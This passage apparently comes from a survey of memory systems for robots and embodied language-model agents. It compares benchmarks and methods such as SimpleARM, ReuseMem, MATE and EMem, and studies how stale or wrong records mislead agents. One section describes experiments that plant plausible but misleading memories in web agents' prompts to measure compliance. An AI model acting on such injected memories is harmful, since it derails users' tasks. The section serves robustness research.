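| People | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Policy with correct subgoals | 83.9% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 64.0% | 84.1% |
| FrameSamp | 69.2% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| MemER | 49.2% | 56.2% | 40.3% | 27.3% | 43.3% |
| Ledger | 66.8% | 86.7% | 60.7% | 43.0% | 64.3% |
| SimpleARM | 57.0% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 54.5% | 67.2% |

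Dieudonné, Jedlicki and Yang tested FrameSamp, MemER and Ledger in one set of runs for *Where Memory Belongs* (2026), while Zhang and colleagues tested SimpleARM separately. The order of the top two methods is uncertain because they are less than three points apart, use different language models and have not been compared directly. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus scored 42.1 points higher on RoboMME than the study's own base policy, but that gain can't be ranked against these success rates.

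Zhang and colleagues also list a baseline "without memory" at 32.7 percent, but it may have had some memory. Dieudonné and colleagues report nearly identical task scores for a policy whose subgoals come from a fine-tuned vision-language model, and *RoboMME* describes that model as receiving its own earlier subgoals. Those earlier subgoals could explain how the baseline placed a cube the right number of times in 92.7 percent of episodes.

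### MemER: choosing keyframes

MemER, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, stores selected images instead of evenly spaced ones. A high-level policy, a vision-language model fine-tuned on video, processes the most recent frames and marks any it will need later. It adds these keyframes to its input for later decisions and outputs a text instruction, such as which container to lift. A separate low-level policy carries out the instruction using the current view. The remembered images affect the arm's movements only through the instruction, so the low-level policy doesn't have to process a long history.

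This works well when a single frame contains the answer. In Dieudonné and colleagues' runs, MemER lifted the right container in 82.0 percent of episodes in which the robot first pressed a button, against 26.7 percent for FrameSamp. On the highlighted cubes, MemER scored 73.3 percent and FrameSamp 20.0 percent. When the containers then swapped places, MemER fell to 22.0 percent. A keyframe of the blue cube going under the left container is still accurate after a swap, but the robot also has to know where that container went, and a single frame may not show that. A single frame also doesn't show how often something has happened, and MemER succeeded in 2.0 percent of episodes on the task of stopping the moving cube.

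### SimpleARM: storing the answer instead of the image

SimpleARM, the system Zhang and colleagues built, keeps no frames for later viewing. It stores facts worked out from them: which container covers which cube, how many swings the robot has completed, or the order of turns in a route. It needs no training and leaves the weights of both the subgoal model and the action policy unchanged. For the instruction to lift the container hiding the blue cube, it proceeds as follows:

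1. A language model reads the instruction and lists what to track, here the link between the cube and its cover.
2. Perception tools watch the scene. When they have enough evidence that a container has covered the blue cube, the system stores the link and follows that container through any swaps.
3. The subgoal model proposes lifting a container. Which one depends on the past, so the system looks up the link.
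4. It finds that container in the current camera image and puts its position into the subgoal, which the action policy carries out.

If the system finds no matching record, or can't see the container, it passes on the original subgoal unchanged.

On the same 800 episodes, SimpleARM succeeded in 542 and FrameSamp in 369. SimpleARM succeeded in 254 episodes where FrameSamp failed, but FrameSamp succeeded in 81 where SimpleARM failed, so the stored facts were not better everywhere. FrameSamp's clearest advantage was in stopping the moving cube, where SimpleARM never succeeded. That task depends on judging motion from closely spaced frames, which none of SimpleARM's three kinds of record captures. Those three kinds closely match the other RoboMME tasks, so SimpleARM may score lower on tasks its designers had not seen.

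When Zhang and colleagues removed one kind of record at a time, success fell sharply only on the tasks that used it. Removing routes lowered success by 68 points on the two tasks that involve retracing a path, and removing counts lowered it by 62 points on the swinging task. When the system had stored a route but never looked it up, removing the route changed success by less than a point. Overall success also fell by 11.9 points when a vision-language model decided at every subgoal whether to consult memory, partly because the model brought in irrelevant records and overwrote subgoals that the current image should have determined.

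Errors in a compact record also carry over fully into what the robot does. The robot succeeded in 82 of 88 episodes when its count of swings was exact, but failed in all 17 when the count was too low. In 25 of 27 failures on the simpler of the two button-and-container tasks, the system's own checks had accepted every container it was following, so either it was following the wrong one without detecting the error, or the arm failed for another reason. Zhang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation.

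### Inside the policy or outside it?

FrameSamp keeps memory inside the network that moves the arm, while SimpleARM keeps it outside. Dieudonné and colleagues argue that each place suits a different kind of information. They would keep what the robot has just seen and done, such as the rhythm of a movement, inside the network because words describe it badly. They would keep what has happened to objects outside the network, in a record that remains when an object disappears from view and that a person can read or correct.

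Their system, Ledger, has both. For each object, the outside record holds a description, its position in the image, the periods when it stayed still, and the time when something covered it. Once an object is covered, its recorded position follows the cover. Two positions count as the same place if they are less than about one object's width apart. If a cube rested at a target's position, the system can work out that the cube was on the target, and it can count these periods to find out how often this happened. If the task starts with a demonstration video, a vision-language model also writes down the order of events.

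Claude Sonnet 5 reads the record each time the robot finishes a step, about 2.7 times per episode. It then sends the policy either a target position or an empty subgoal. After an empty subgoal, the policy relies on its own frame memory for the rest of the episode. The researchers trained one set of weights to handle both cases by sometimes including the subgoal and sometimes leaving it out.

The results support the argument best for objects. On permanence tasks, tracking the objects' current positions was enough. A version of Ledger with no record of past events scored 87.2 percent, about the same as the full system, while FrameSamp scored 25.7. On reference tasks, the full record scored 60.7 percent, compared with 32.7 for current positions alone and 37.3 for frame memory. Outside memory could also lower success. When the robot had to move a cube in the manner shown, Claude gave it a target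 position instead of leaving the movement to the policy, and success was 60.7 percent instead of 76.0.

SimpleARM's results weaken the argument for keeping demonstrated movements inside the policy. SimpleARM retraced patterns from a list of moves stored outside the policy in 93.3 percent of episodes, compared with 55.3 percent for FrameSamp and 42.0 percent for Ledger. On the route around the sticks, however, FrameSamp scored 63.3 percent, higher than even the policy that received correct subgoals, at 55.6 percent. Whether memory works outside the policy may depend less on its subject than on whether the system can write it as a few exact facts, which is possible for the turns of a pattern but not for the moment to press a button.

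The two places can also complement each other. On RoboDojo's memory tasks, *Toward Agentic Robotics* found that an outside agent running on Claude Opus raised π0.5's score from 3.3 to 43.3 percent. The policy DM0.5 already scored 44.2 percent alone, and the agent raised that to 59.2 percent.

### ReuseMem: recording before the goal is known

SimpleARM receives the instruction before it starts to watch, so it can select what to track, but a household robot often gets its instruction only afterwards. *ReuseMem* (Kang, Jung et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees what is in two cases before someone closes and moves them. A user might later ask for the case with the USB drive and then ask the robot to return it. The robot would need to remember what was in the case for the first request and where the case stood for the second.

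Surprise-based selection picks which frames to keep at recording time. ReuseMem instead stores an entry for every observation and postpones the choice. Its Writer compresses each observation into 16 tokens without information about future goals. If a new view closely matches a stored one, the Writer saves the appearance only once but keeps a separate entry for each time it was seen, preserving the order of events.

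When a request arrives, a Reader selects 24 frames: four reference frames, three supporting frames for each, and eight evenly spaced frames. The policy adds seven recent frames and the current one, for a total of 32 frames and again 512 tokens. These tokens adjust the movement through the same scale and shift as in FrameSamp. The old frames show which case is the right one and where it was originally, and the current image shows where to grasp it now.

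No one labels the frames the Reader should choose. In training, it proposes several selections, and the system measures how well the policy predicts an expert's movements with each. If U is the prediction error of a selection, its preference weight is

p = exp(−U / T) / Σ exp(−U / T)

where the sum runs over all the selections and T controls how sharply the system favours the best. With errors of 0.2 and 0.4 and T = 0.1, for example, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The Reader learns to match these weights. The error is an average over several current scenes for the same goal, which favours frames that remain useful after objects have moved.

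The main tests used four tasks based on RoboMME, with 50 recordings per task and two later goals per recording. "Both goals" counts a recording only if the robot achieves each goal from the same restored starting state. "In sequence" means one after the other without a reset.

| Memory | Single goals | Both goals | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| MemER | 39.3% | 20.0% | 20.5% |
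| 24 evenly spaced frames | 54.0% | 36.0% | 35.0% |
| ReuseMem | 74.5% | 60.5% | 58.0% |

ReuseMem beat evenly spaced frames by 24.5 points on achieving both goals, the paper's headline gain, and by 20.5 points on single goals. Both versions had the same base policy, demonstrations, training budget and number of frames, so the comparison is good evidence that choosing frames by their use for action helps. MemER used the released benchmark version without this training, so its lower scores are weaker evidence. ReuseMem also struggled with swapped hidden objects, achieving both goals in only 30 percent of recordings. Kang and colleagues also tried the method on a physical tabletop arm, in two scenarios with 20 recordings each.

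### Carrying experience to the next task

Most of these memories last only until the task ends. SimpleARM erases its records between episodes, and Torne and colleagues leave memory across weeks or months to future work. ReuseMem goes a little further by using one recording for several requests in the same scene. Robots can also use memory to learn from earlier attempts how to carry out a later one.

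*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared the two uses on simple tabletop tasks. Summaries of the current episode had no effect on performance or made it slightly worse. Summaries of ten earlier episodes of the same task, which described what the robot and objects could do, improved performance. Everything on the table was in the camera's view, so summaries of the current episode added little. Earlier episodes could reveal what the action policy was able to do, which images of the table don't show.

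RoboHarness uses past experience when a robot switches from one policy to another. A policy trained on demonstrations that begin with the gripper above the counter may fail if the previous step left the gripper inside a cupboard, even when the instruction is correct. According to Qin and colleagues, RoboHarness retrieves past trajectories, and a motion planner moves the robot to a state from which the next policy can start. Memory therefore changes the policy's starting state without changing its weights.

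*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports that RoboHarness succeeded in 43.3 percent of episodes (26 of 60) on six tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated household benchmark, with ten episodes per task. Its average progress score was 0.658, so many failed runs still completed part of the task. The system combined π0.5, a motion planner and GPT-5.5, and these results don't show how much the retrieved trajectories contributed. An unrelated system with the same name, described in *RoboHarness* (2026), also reuses past runs. It distills them offline into guidance for a policy that stays unchanged.

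*AtomBridge* (2026), a system for laboratory experiments, uses a similar handover. It stores one demonstration of each basic task. Before the next task, a vision model compares pairs of frames from that task's demonstration to find one shortly before the robot touches anything. A planning agent then works out how to move the robot from its current position to the one in that frame. The software accepts only a fixed set of motion commands and checks them for limit violations and collisions.

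BATON, another system in Qin and colleagues' survey, retrieves the starting conditions recorded for the next skill and compares them with a live image from the robot's wrist camera. This can show whether the object is still where it was in the demonstration, which a collision check doesn't.

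## When a true record leads to a wrong action

Monday's note about the locked drawer was accurate, but on Thursday it kept the robot away from the forks. A true record can mislead a robot because the world has changed, because the robot's software now uses different commands, or because the record comes from a different kind of task. The remedy depends on the cause. Looking again would show that a fork has moved, but it wouldn't fix a command the robot no longer accepts.

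An average can hide negative transfer. Let H be the number of tasks that an agent completes only without retrieved memory, R the number that it completes only with memory, and N the total. Then

change in success rate = (R − H) / N

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 134 household tasks in a text simulator. Retrieved records of successful runs caused 38 failures and 13 successes, so the success rate fell by 25/134, or 18.7 percentage points. If they had caused 38 of each, the success rate would have stayed the same, even though memory would have made 38 tasks fail. On a physical robot, the same comparison would need repeated trials, because a gripper can slip in one run and not in the next.

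### Old facts that the history contradicts

EmbodiedMemory-Bench, the set of simulated 3D homes that the locked-drawer example comes from, has 2,554 episodes. In each, the agent receives a history of earlier activity and then has up to eight actions to complete a new task. The episodes fall into four families, each with its own definition of a repeated mistake.

| Task family | Episodes | What the agent must do | What counts as a repeated mistake |
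|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | 1,036 | Find an object that was visible during an earlier task | Going first to the wrong type of furniture |
| Dynamic tracking | 1,052 | Use an object's latest place or state | Going first to an old or otherwise wrong place |
| Interaction failure | 263 | Avoid a container that proved unusable | Trying the same action on it again |
| Experience generalisation | 203 | Apply a rule from past corrections to a new object | Putting the object where the rule does not allow |

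The benchmark reports an error recurrence rate (ERR) alongside success. For a family of N episodes,

ERR = (1/N) Σ min(1, Eᵢ / max(1, Kᵢ))

where Eᵢ is the number of repeated mistakes in episode i and Kᵢ is the number of decisions that depend on memory. Every released episode has one such decision, so ERR is simply the share of episodes with at least one repeated mistake. If an agent makes 0, 1, 3 and 0 such mistakes in four episodes, its ERR is 50 percent. An agent that goes to the old place, notices the mistake and still finishes the task counts as both a success and a recurrence. The detailed rules match only actions that the simulator carries out successfully, so they may miss a pull on a drawer that is still locked.

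Of the 16 models Liang and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash did best, with an average success rate of 64.2 percent and an ERR of 21.3 percent. It was weakest at dynamic tracking, where it succeeded in 53.9 percent of episodes and repeated a mistake in 34.9 percent. Several models built for robotics did much worse than general-purpose ones. RynnBrain-8B, for example, averaged 3.6 percent, so training for spatial tasks doesn't necessarily teach a model to use a long history.

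The researchers also sorted 400 failures by cause. In 61.3 percent, the failure began when the model acted on a memory that its own history contradicted, for example by returning to a place where an object no longer was. The model had the full history as text in its context, so the newer fact was available when it acted on the older one. All 400 failures came from GPT-5.4-mini, 100 from each family, so the figure may not hold for stronger models or for the mix of tasks in a real home.

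Another experiment on 800 episodes varied the history but kept the task the same. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 36.6 percent of episodes with the full history. Its success rate fell to 15.2 percent when the researchers replaced the decisive record with a neutral one, and rose to 69.1 percent when the model received only a short statement of the decisive fact. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding that fact among unrelated events. Adding as many past images as would fit lowered success from 36.6 to 26.2 percent and made the input almost five times longer. Stored frames did help in MeMoREval, but there the agent could choose which frames to request.

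Liang and colleagues' conclusion from this experiment, that success on the benchmark requires memory, holds on average but not for the interaction-failure family. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 19.0 percent of those episodes with the full history and 20.5 percent without the decisive record. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 12.5 percent in both conditions. Neither model measurably benefited from the record in a long log, though GPT-5.4-mini could use the fact about the locked container when the history contained nothing else, and its success rate then reached 48.0 percent.

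### Spatial, event and scene memory

Embodied-Memorizer (EMem), the external memory that Liang and colleagues built, has three stores. Spatial memory holds the latest known place and state of each object. Event memory keeps a list of actions and their results, along with rules the model derives from repeated corrections. Scene memory holds selected captioned images and links objects to their rooms, so that a mug in the kitchen isn't confused with one in the bedroom.

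Spatial memory removes outdated facts by replacing them. Let Lₜ(v) be the stored relations of object v at time t, r a newly observed relation, and F(r) the relations that cannot be true at the same time as r. The update is

Lₜ(v) = (Lₜ₋₁(v) \ F(r)) ∪ {r}

where the backslash means "without". If the robot sees the fork in the top drawer, "fork in top drawer" replaces "fork in bottom drawer", while the fork's colour and other properties stay. The event list still contains the earlier sighting, so the robot keeps its history but doesn't have to work out from it where the fork is now.

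The table compares GPT-5.4-mini with the full text history, with EMem, and with TeleMem, the strongest rival memory system in the test.

| Task family | Full history | EMem | TeleMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | 55.1% | 71.2% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic tracking | 25.8% | 58.1% | 72.0% |
| Interaction failure | 19.0% | 44.1% | 4.2% |
| Experience generalisation | 41.4% | 62.1% | 25.1% |
| Average | 35.3% | 58.9% | 37.8% |

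EMem had the best average by a wide margin, but TeleMem was better at keeping track of moved objects. Removing any one of EMem's stores lowered the average by 11 or 12 points. Without spatial memory, the score for dynamic tracking fell to 46.1 percent, and without event memory, the score for interaction failure fell to 27.4 percent. EMem also made some models worse at certain tasks. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's success at passive observation fell from 58.5 to 52.1 percent, even though its average rose.

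EMem would probably not solve Thursday's problem. It can keep a record of a lasting failure, such as a locked drawer, after a single event, and it doesn't discard such records for being old. Its instructions also tell the model never to repeat an action while the reason for the earlier failure still holds. If someone had since unlocked the drawer, the robot's own history wouldn't show it.

### Changes outside the robot's view

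*EvoNav-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of hidden change with objects that move. A simulated robot has to find three to five objects in the same home, one after another. Before each new search, the simulator has a 50 percent chance of rearranging one room outside the robot's view, and the robot gets no notice. Most objects stay where they were, so the robot's records are still mostly useful.

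The researchers tested existing navigation systems and three simple strategies of their own in 365 searches across 90 homes. The first strategy keeps all stored object locations but explores again when the floor layout conflicts with its map. The second erases everything before each search. The third keeps its records and checks them on arrival. If the object isn't there, it deletes the entry and continues searching.

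The table shows success rates for these strategies and for MSGNav, the best of the existing systems. MSGNav also checks whether it has reached the right object, but doesn't remove the outdated entry. With "perfect labels", the simulator identified every object. With "vision models", the robot had to identify objects from its images.

| Strategy | Moved target, perfect labels | Unmoved target, perfect labels | Moved target, vision models | Unmoved target, vision models |
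|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | 54.1% | 65.1% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| Erase records | 60.6% | 61.4% | 44.0% | 49.4% |
| Keep and check | 68.8% | 66.3% | 52.3% | 47.9% |
| MSGNav | 51.4% | 64.5% | 50.7% | 57.8% |

With perfect labels, keeping records instead of erasing them gained the robot 3.7 points on objects that had stayed in place but lost it 6.5 points on objects that had moved. With vision models, the gain almost vanished and the loss grew to 14.6 points, probably because the records then included misidentified objects as well as outdated locations. Keeping records still shortened the robot's routes. Its path-weighted score, which rewards direct routes, rose from 45.1 to 48.8 with perfect labels and from 29.6 to 32.5 with vision models.

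In a more controlled test, the robot had already seen its target before searching for it in both an unchanged and a rearranged home. In unchanged homes, every method that kept object records beat the one that erased them. In rearranged homes, the success rates of the methods that kept records dropped sharply, while the rate of the method that erased them fell by only 2.2 points. The method that kept records without checking them now did worse than the one that erased them. This is good evidence that the old records caused the failures, since rearranging the home made the search barely harder for a robot that had none.

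Checking on arrival works for records that lead the robot to a place, such as the bottom drawer for a fork. A record that leads it to avoid the top drawer is harder to correct, because the robot never goes there to check. EvoNav-Bench doesn't test this problem, because it only relocates objects and has no drawers that lock or unlock.

*Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) describes a benchmark of 54 simulated scenes in which an agent can also predict where an object has gone. In some tasks the agent inspects the most likely place, and in others it weighs the probability of each place against the effort of reaching it. In one group of tasks, further hidden changes can occur while the agent is searching.

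### Commands in an old format

A robot's software can change while the household stays the same. Suppose an earlier version accepted "put fork in drawer" and the current one accepts only "move fork to drawer". A record of a successful run under the old version would still describe the right steps in the right order, but the robot would fail if it copied the old commands.

Li and colleagues found a case of this in ALFWorld, the text simulator of household tasks. For each of the 134 test tasks, their agent retrieved ten records from a pool of 252 successful runs. Those runs came from MemP, an earlier memory project that used an older set of action commands. The planner, an openly available 2024 model called Qwen2.5-14B, completed 97 tasks (72.4 percent) with no retrieved memory and 27 (20.1 percent) with the full records.

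The researchers then used a fixed list of replacements to change only the outdated commands, which altered 19 of 877 lines, or about 2 percent. Success rose to 82.1 percent, 9.7 points higher than without memory. Such a small change can matter this much because one command may decide a whole task. If the agent can't put an object down, it fails every task that ends with placing one. ALFWorld's reply to a failed command also doesn't indicate that the wording was the problem.

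An old command could do harm on a physical robot. A controller would reject an unknown name, but it might accept a stored gripper height that was correct before the gripper was replaced with a longer one.

### Separating format from length

The ten full records totaled more than 15,000 tokens, so their length could also have confused the model. If shortening them also removed outdated commands, it would be unclear which change made the difference. Li and colleagues therefore varied length and format separately, using the same retrieved records and limiting the short versions to 2,048 tokens. They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B.

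| Memory in the prompt | Average tokens | 14B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved records | – | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records, old commands | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Shortened records, old commands | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records, corrected commands | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Shortened records, corrected commands | about 1,500 | 70.9% | 83.6% |
| Corrected actions only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |
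| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |

For the 14B model, correcting the commands while keeping almost all of the text recovered 62 points, whereas cutting the text by 87 percent and leaving the old commands in place recovered only 3. Once the commands were right, shortening the records lowered success by 11.2 points, presumably because it cut useful steps.

For the 72B model, shortening the uncorrected records recovered 11.2 points, and correcting the commands in the shortened records added only 3 more. Some of the 11.2 points may still be due to format, since shorter records contain fewer old commands to copy. The two shortened versions also differ in that one fills leftover space with part of the next record, while the other normally keeps only whole records. Format is the best-supported explanation for the small model's collapse, but length may explain more of the larger model's losses.

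MATE, short for Memory Adaptation for Task-Conditioned Execution, is the method that Li and colleagues propose. It works on records after the system has retrieved them:

1. It removes old instructions to the agent, which could compete with the current ones.
2. It splits each record into actions, with the observation before and after each one.
3. It replaces outdated commands that exactly match an entry in its list and leaves all others unchanged.
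4. It adds a note about the current commands and fits the result into a fixed number of tokens.

MATE makes no further calls to a language model, and the same input always produces the same output. Without the replacement step, the 14B model's success fell from 81.3 to 51.5 percent. That was still above the 23.1 percent for shortened records with old commands, so the other steps may help an agent handle an outdated format. But the separate test of removing old instructions was inconclusive.

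In MATE, the observations before and after each action had no measurable benefit of their own. With the 14B model, MATE succeeded on 15 tasks where a bare list of corrected actions failed, and it failed on 12 where the list succeeded. Results were the same on the other 107 tasks, and the list used less than a fifth as many tokens. MATE's advantage over using no retrieved memory was statistically significant for the 72B model but not for the 14B model.

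When the memory pool contained new runs in the current format, the problem disappeared on average. The 14B model completed 79.9 percent of tasks with full records and 76.9 percent with MATE, compared with 72.4 percent without memory. On 149 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of simple science experiments, full records raised success from 25.5 to 38.3 percent, and MATE raised it to 36.9 percent. A team that can collect new records after a software change may not need MATE. MATE also depends on someone knowing which new command corresponds to each old one, and it can't repair a command missing from its list.

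### A similar task with the opposite goal

A record can be recent and in the right format but belong to a different kind of task. "Heat the potato and put it on the counter" differs from "cool the potato and put it on the counter" by one word, so a similarity search for the cooling task may rank the heating record highly. If the planner copies that record, it will use the microwave instead of the fridge.

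*STRATA* (2026) reports an extreme example from ScienceWorld. In a group of tasks about finding living things, a memory system called Hermes retrieved a detailed procedure for a similarly worded but opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task.

The paper suggests that specific procedures are both useful and dangerous because an agent can carry them out directly. General advice is safer but helps less. STRATA keeps the specific procedures and adds "contrast edges", links between experiences with opposing goals. When a search finds one of these experiences, the link also brings in a warning and a record that points to the right action. Creating these links by rule raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7 and the ALFWorld score from 89.5 to 98.6. In three tasks designed as traps,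 retrieval supplied the warning every time, but the outcome still depended on whether the language model followed it.

A system can also store the conditions for using a procedure. *EmbodiExp* (2026) describes one that splits past runs into procedures for parts of a task and gives each procedure two tests, one for when to use it and one for whether it worked. The agent checks the first test against the current state before using the procedure, and moves on only after confirming the result. In one case, it couldn't yet find a drill, so it completed other parts of the task and resumed the search later. The system completed 68.0 percent of tasks in EB-Habitat, another simulated household benchmark, and 68.3 percent in EB-ALFRED, 10 and 9 points above the strongest rivals. These overall scores don't show how much of the gain comes from testing when a procedure applies.

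### From the first decision to the final result

*The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) traced how often agents ignore a misleading memory, or follow it briefly and then recover. Its agents work in web browsers, and the paper notes that its results may not transfer to robots. The misleading memories were also not true records, because people or a language model wrote them to be plausible but wrong for the task. One advises the agent to write a product review from the account page and to avoid the product's own page, where the review form is. The study therefore shows what agents do with bad advice once it is in the prompt, whatever its origin.

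The researchers used 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and five models: two sizes of Qwen3.5, two of Gemma 4, and Gemini-3-Flash. They divided each run into three stages:

- Entry is the first decision that the memory can influence.
- Propagation is the continued effect on later actions.
- Recovery is the return to a correct course.

**Entry.** With the misleading memory visible throughout, the models followed its advice in their first action on 63 to 72 percent of tasks, according to a language model that judged each action. The rate was similar for weak and strong models, but the cost was not. Chen and colleagues measure this cost as

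damage per compliance = (1/|C|) Σ (yᵢ⁰ − yᵢᶜ)

where C is the set of tasks on which the model followed the advice, and yᵢ⁰ and yᵢᶜ are 1 for success and 0 for failure on task i without and with the memory. Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice on 51 tasks. It completed 25 of them without the memory and 12 with it, so the damage was 13/51, or 25.5 points. For the smallest Gemma model, it was only 2.1 points, which could easily be chance.

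Showing Qwen3.5-27B the misleading memory at every step did 2.4 times as much harm as showing it only at the first step. The memory also did less harm in shorter tasks. It had little effect in MiniWoB++, a set of web tasks that take about three steps.

After a misleading memory changed their actions, the two Qwen models returned to the actions they took without memory in about 13 percent of cases. The two Gemma models did so in almost a third of cases, so recovery depended on the type of model and not just its size.

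The 77 tasks probably exaggerate the harm, because the researchers chose them for their sensitivity to memory. On 684 WebArena tasks not selected this way, memories generated from the agents' own runs lowered average success by 1.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and raised it by 1.7 points for the larger one. Chen and colleagues therefore built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 longer browser tasks with a known correct path and a tempting wrong one. The table shows the change in points with each kind of memory visible throughout.

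| Model | Success without memory | Helpful memory | Misleading memory | Memory from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

Memory from an unrelated task on the same kind of site made little difference, so the harm came from what the misleading text advised, not from the extra text itself. The paper emphasises that stronger models lost more, but they also had more successes to lose. Each of the three open models ended with a success rate of 1.3 percent, or 3 of 231 tasks. Gemini-3-Flash lost about 79 percent of its successes, a smaller share than any of the others.

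MemTrapBench reports different results for both the first stage and recovery. With misleading memory, the open models followed the advice in their first action in at most 7.8 percent of runs. The advice concerned later choices, and it affected those. In 45 to 61 percent of runs, the agent returned to actions like those in its run without memory, but by then it had often submitted the wrong form or closed the wrong window.

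Misleading advice did the most damage when the agent could carry it out. The researchers rewrote some of the misleading memories to mention buttons that weren't on the page. Success was 29.7 points higher for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.4 points higher for Gemma-4-26B with these memories than with misleading memories about real buttons. For a household robot, a memory that points to the wrong drawer would be more dangerous if the robot can open that drawer than if the drawer no longer exists.

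A general warning to verify the memory before acting helped only partly. With Qwen3.5-27B, it reduced the harm from misleading memories by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful ones by 11 points. A more selective policy was to try each task without memory first and retry with helpful memory only after a failure. This raised the same model's success rate from 22.5 to 53.7 percent, about the same as using helpful memory from the start (53.2 percent). The retry policy avoids disrupting tasks the agent can already do, but it needs a reliable sign that the first attempt failed and, for a robot, a way to start again from the state in which that attempt left the kitchen.

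## How mistakes return to memory and spread

If the robot fails to find a fork on Thursday, it may store the false note "no forks in the kitchen". Because of that note, it might not search the drawers on Friday.

Mistakes can return in two ways. In error propagation, an agent retrieves a stored mistake and repeats it in a later task. In error reproduction, a mistaken rule shapes new runs, and the system then derives the same rule from those runs. Error reproduction is harder to stop because deleting the rule leaves the runs it influenced in memory.

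### Experience following

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how mistakes spread in three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, and another identified attacks on internet-connected devices. The third, AgentDriver, planned a car's path over the next three seconds in each of 2,000 recorded driving scenes, without moving a real vehicle. A plan succeeded if it stayed close enough, on average, to the recorded path.

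Before each prediction, the system found the stored situation most like the current one, based on the car's state, goal and recent movement, and showed it to the agent along with its stored path. The more alike the two situations were, the more the new path resembled the old one. Xiong and colleagues call this experience following. It makes good records useful, but an agent also copies a bad path most closely when the old situation looks most like the new one. Close matches become more common as memory fills.

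The evidence for this is a set of running averages over the whole sequence of tasks. These averages show that both kinds of similarity rise together over time, but not how closely the agent follows any single record. The pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two stronger models of the same period.

### What the system stores

The researchers gave each agent the same starting memory and varied what the system added to it. AgentDriver began with 180 driving examples that contained correct paths.

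| Runs added to memory | Driving: success | Driving: records at the end | Health records: correct | Device attacks: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.53% | 180 | 16.89% | 60.25% |
| All | 32.48% | 2,125 | 13.04% | 60.00% |
| Those a language model approves | 37.03% | 1,161 | 31.35% | 60.67% |
| Those that match the correct answer | 50.94% | 1,178 | 38.86% | 63.33% |

Storing every run made AgentDriver's memory almost twelve times larger and lowered its success rate by eight percentage points. The two versions that checked runs before storing them ended with nearly the same number of records, so the 14-point difference between them comes from which runs they kept. The model's check was lenient and required only that a path head broadly towards the goal, stay on drivable ground and avoid collisions. At a success rate of 37 percent, about 740 of the 2,000 runs succeeded, but memory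 grew by about 980 records, so at least 240 of the added records must have been failures.

The same kind of check worked much better on health records, where it nearly doubled the accuracy of the fixed memory. Checking against the correct answer still worked best for all three agents, but that check stands in for a person reviewing every run, which few households would do. RoboRSI's trials of new skills are one substitute for that review. Selecting records by relevance, novelty or recency would not replace it, because a false record can score as well as a true one on all three, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out.

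An evaluator's bias can also spread to later agents through stored memories. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), the effect was measurable when only 20 percent of the memories carried the bias. Authority bias did not spread in any of 15 runs, so the effect depends on the kind of bias.

### The comparison with error-free records

Storing everything could lower success even if every record were correct, for example because retrieval gets worse as memory grows. To isolate the effect of wrong records, Xiong and colleagues repeated each driving experiment with the same retrieved situations but replaced the path in each record with the correct one. Any difference between the original and repeated experiments had to come from the agent's own stored paths.

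At first, the agent did worse with its own paths than with the corrected ones under every storage rule. This gap widened over time when the system stored everything or relied on the model's check. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 runs the agent did better with its own paths. The widening gap is the study's best evidence that mistakes spread, since a constant number of bad records would not explain why it kept growing.

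The road scenes were recordings, so a bad prediction did not put the car in a worse position for the next task, and mistakes could carry over only through memory. A household robot that puts a fork in the wrong drawer changes its records and also leaves the fork in the wrong place for the next task.

### Deleting by use and by results

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deletion. The first removes records that the system rarely retrieves. If f(t) is the number of times it has retrieved a record by time t, it deletes the record when

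f(t) − f(t′) ≤ α

where t′ is an earlier time. For AgentDriver, this meant one retrieval or none in the last 300 runs. The other rule looks at how useful a record has been. Once the system has retrieved a record at least five times, it averages the results of the runs that used it and deletes the record if the average is too poor. For AgentDriver, the limit was an average error of twice the size allowed for a success.

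| Records deleted | Strict check: success | Strict check: records | Model's check: success | Model's check: records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.94% | 1,178 | 37.04% | 1,161 |
| Rarely retrieved | 50.94% | 467 | 36.39% | 426 |
| Poor results | 51.81% | 846 | 34.02% | 1,019 |
| Both rules combined | 49.81% | 323 | 35.63% | 372 |

With the strict check, deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the memory for the driving task by 60 percent without lowering success. Deleting records based on how useful they had been raised success by 0.9 points for driving, 3.8 for health records and 4.3 for device attacks. But when the language model judged both which records to add and which had been useful, the same rule lowered success by 3.0 points for driving and 7.6 for device attacks, because the model's poor judgments let in bad records and then removed good ones.

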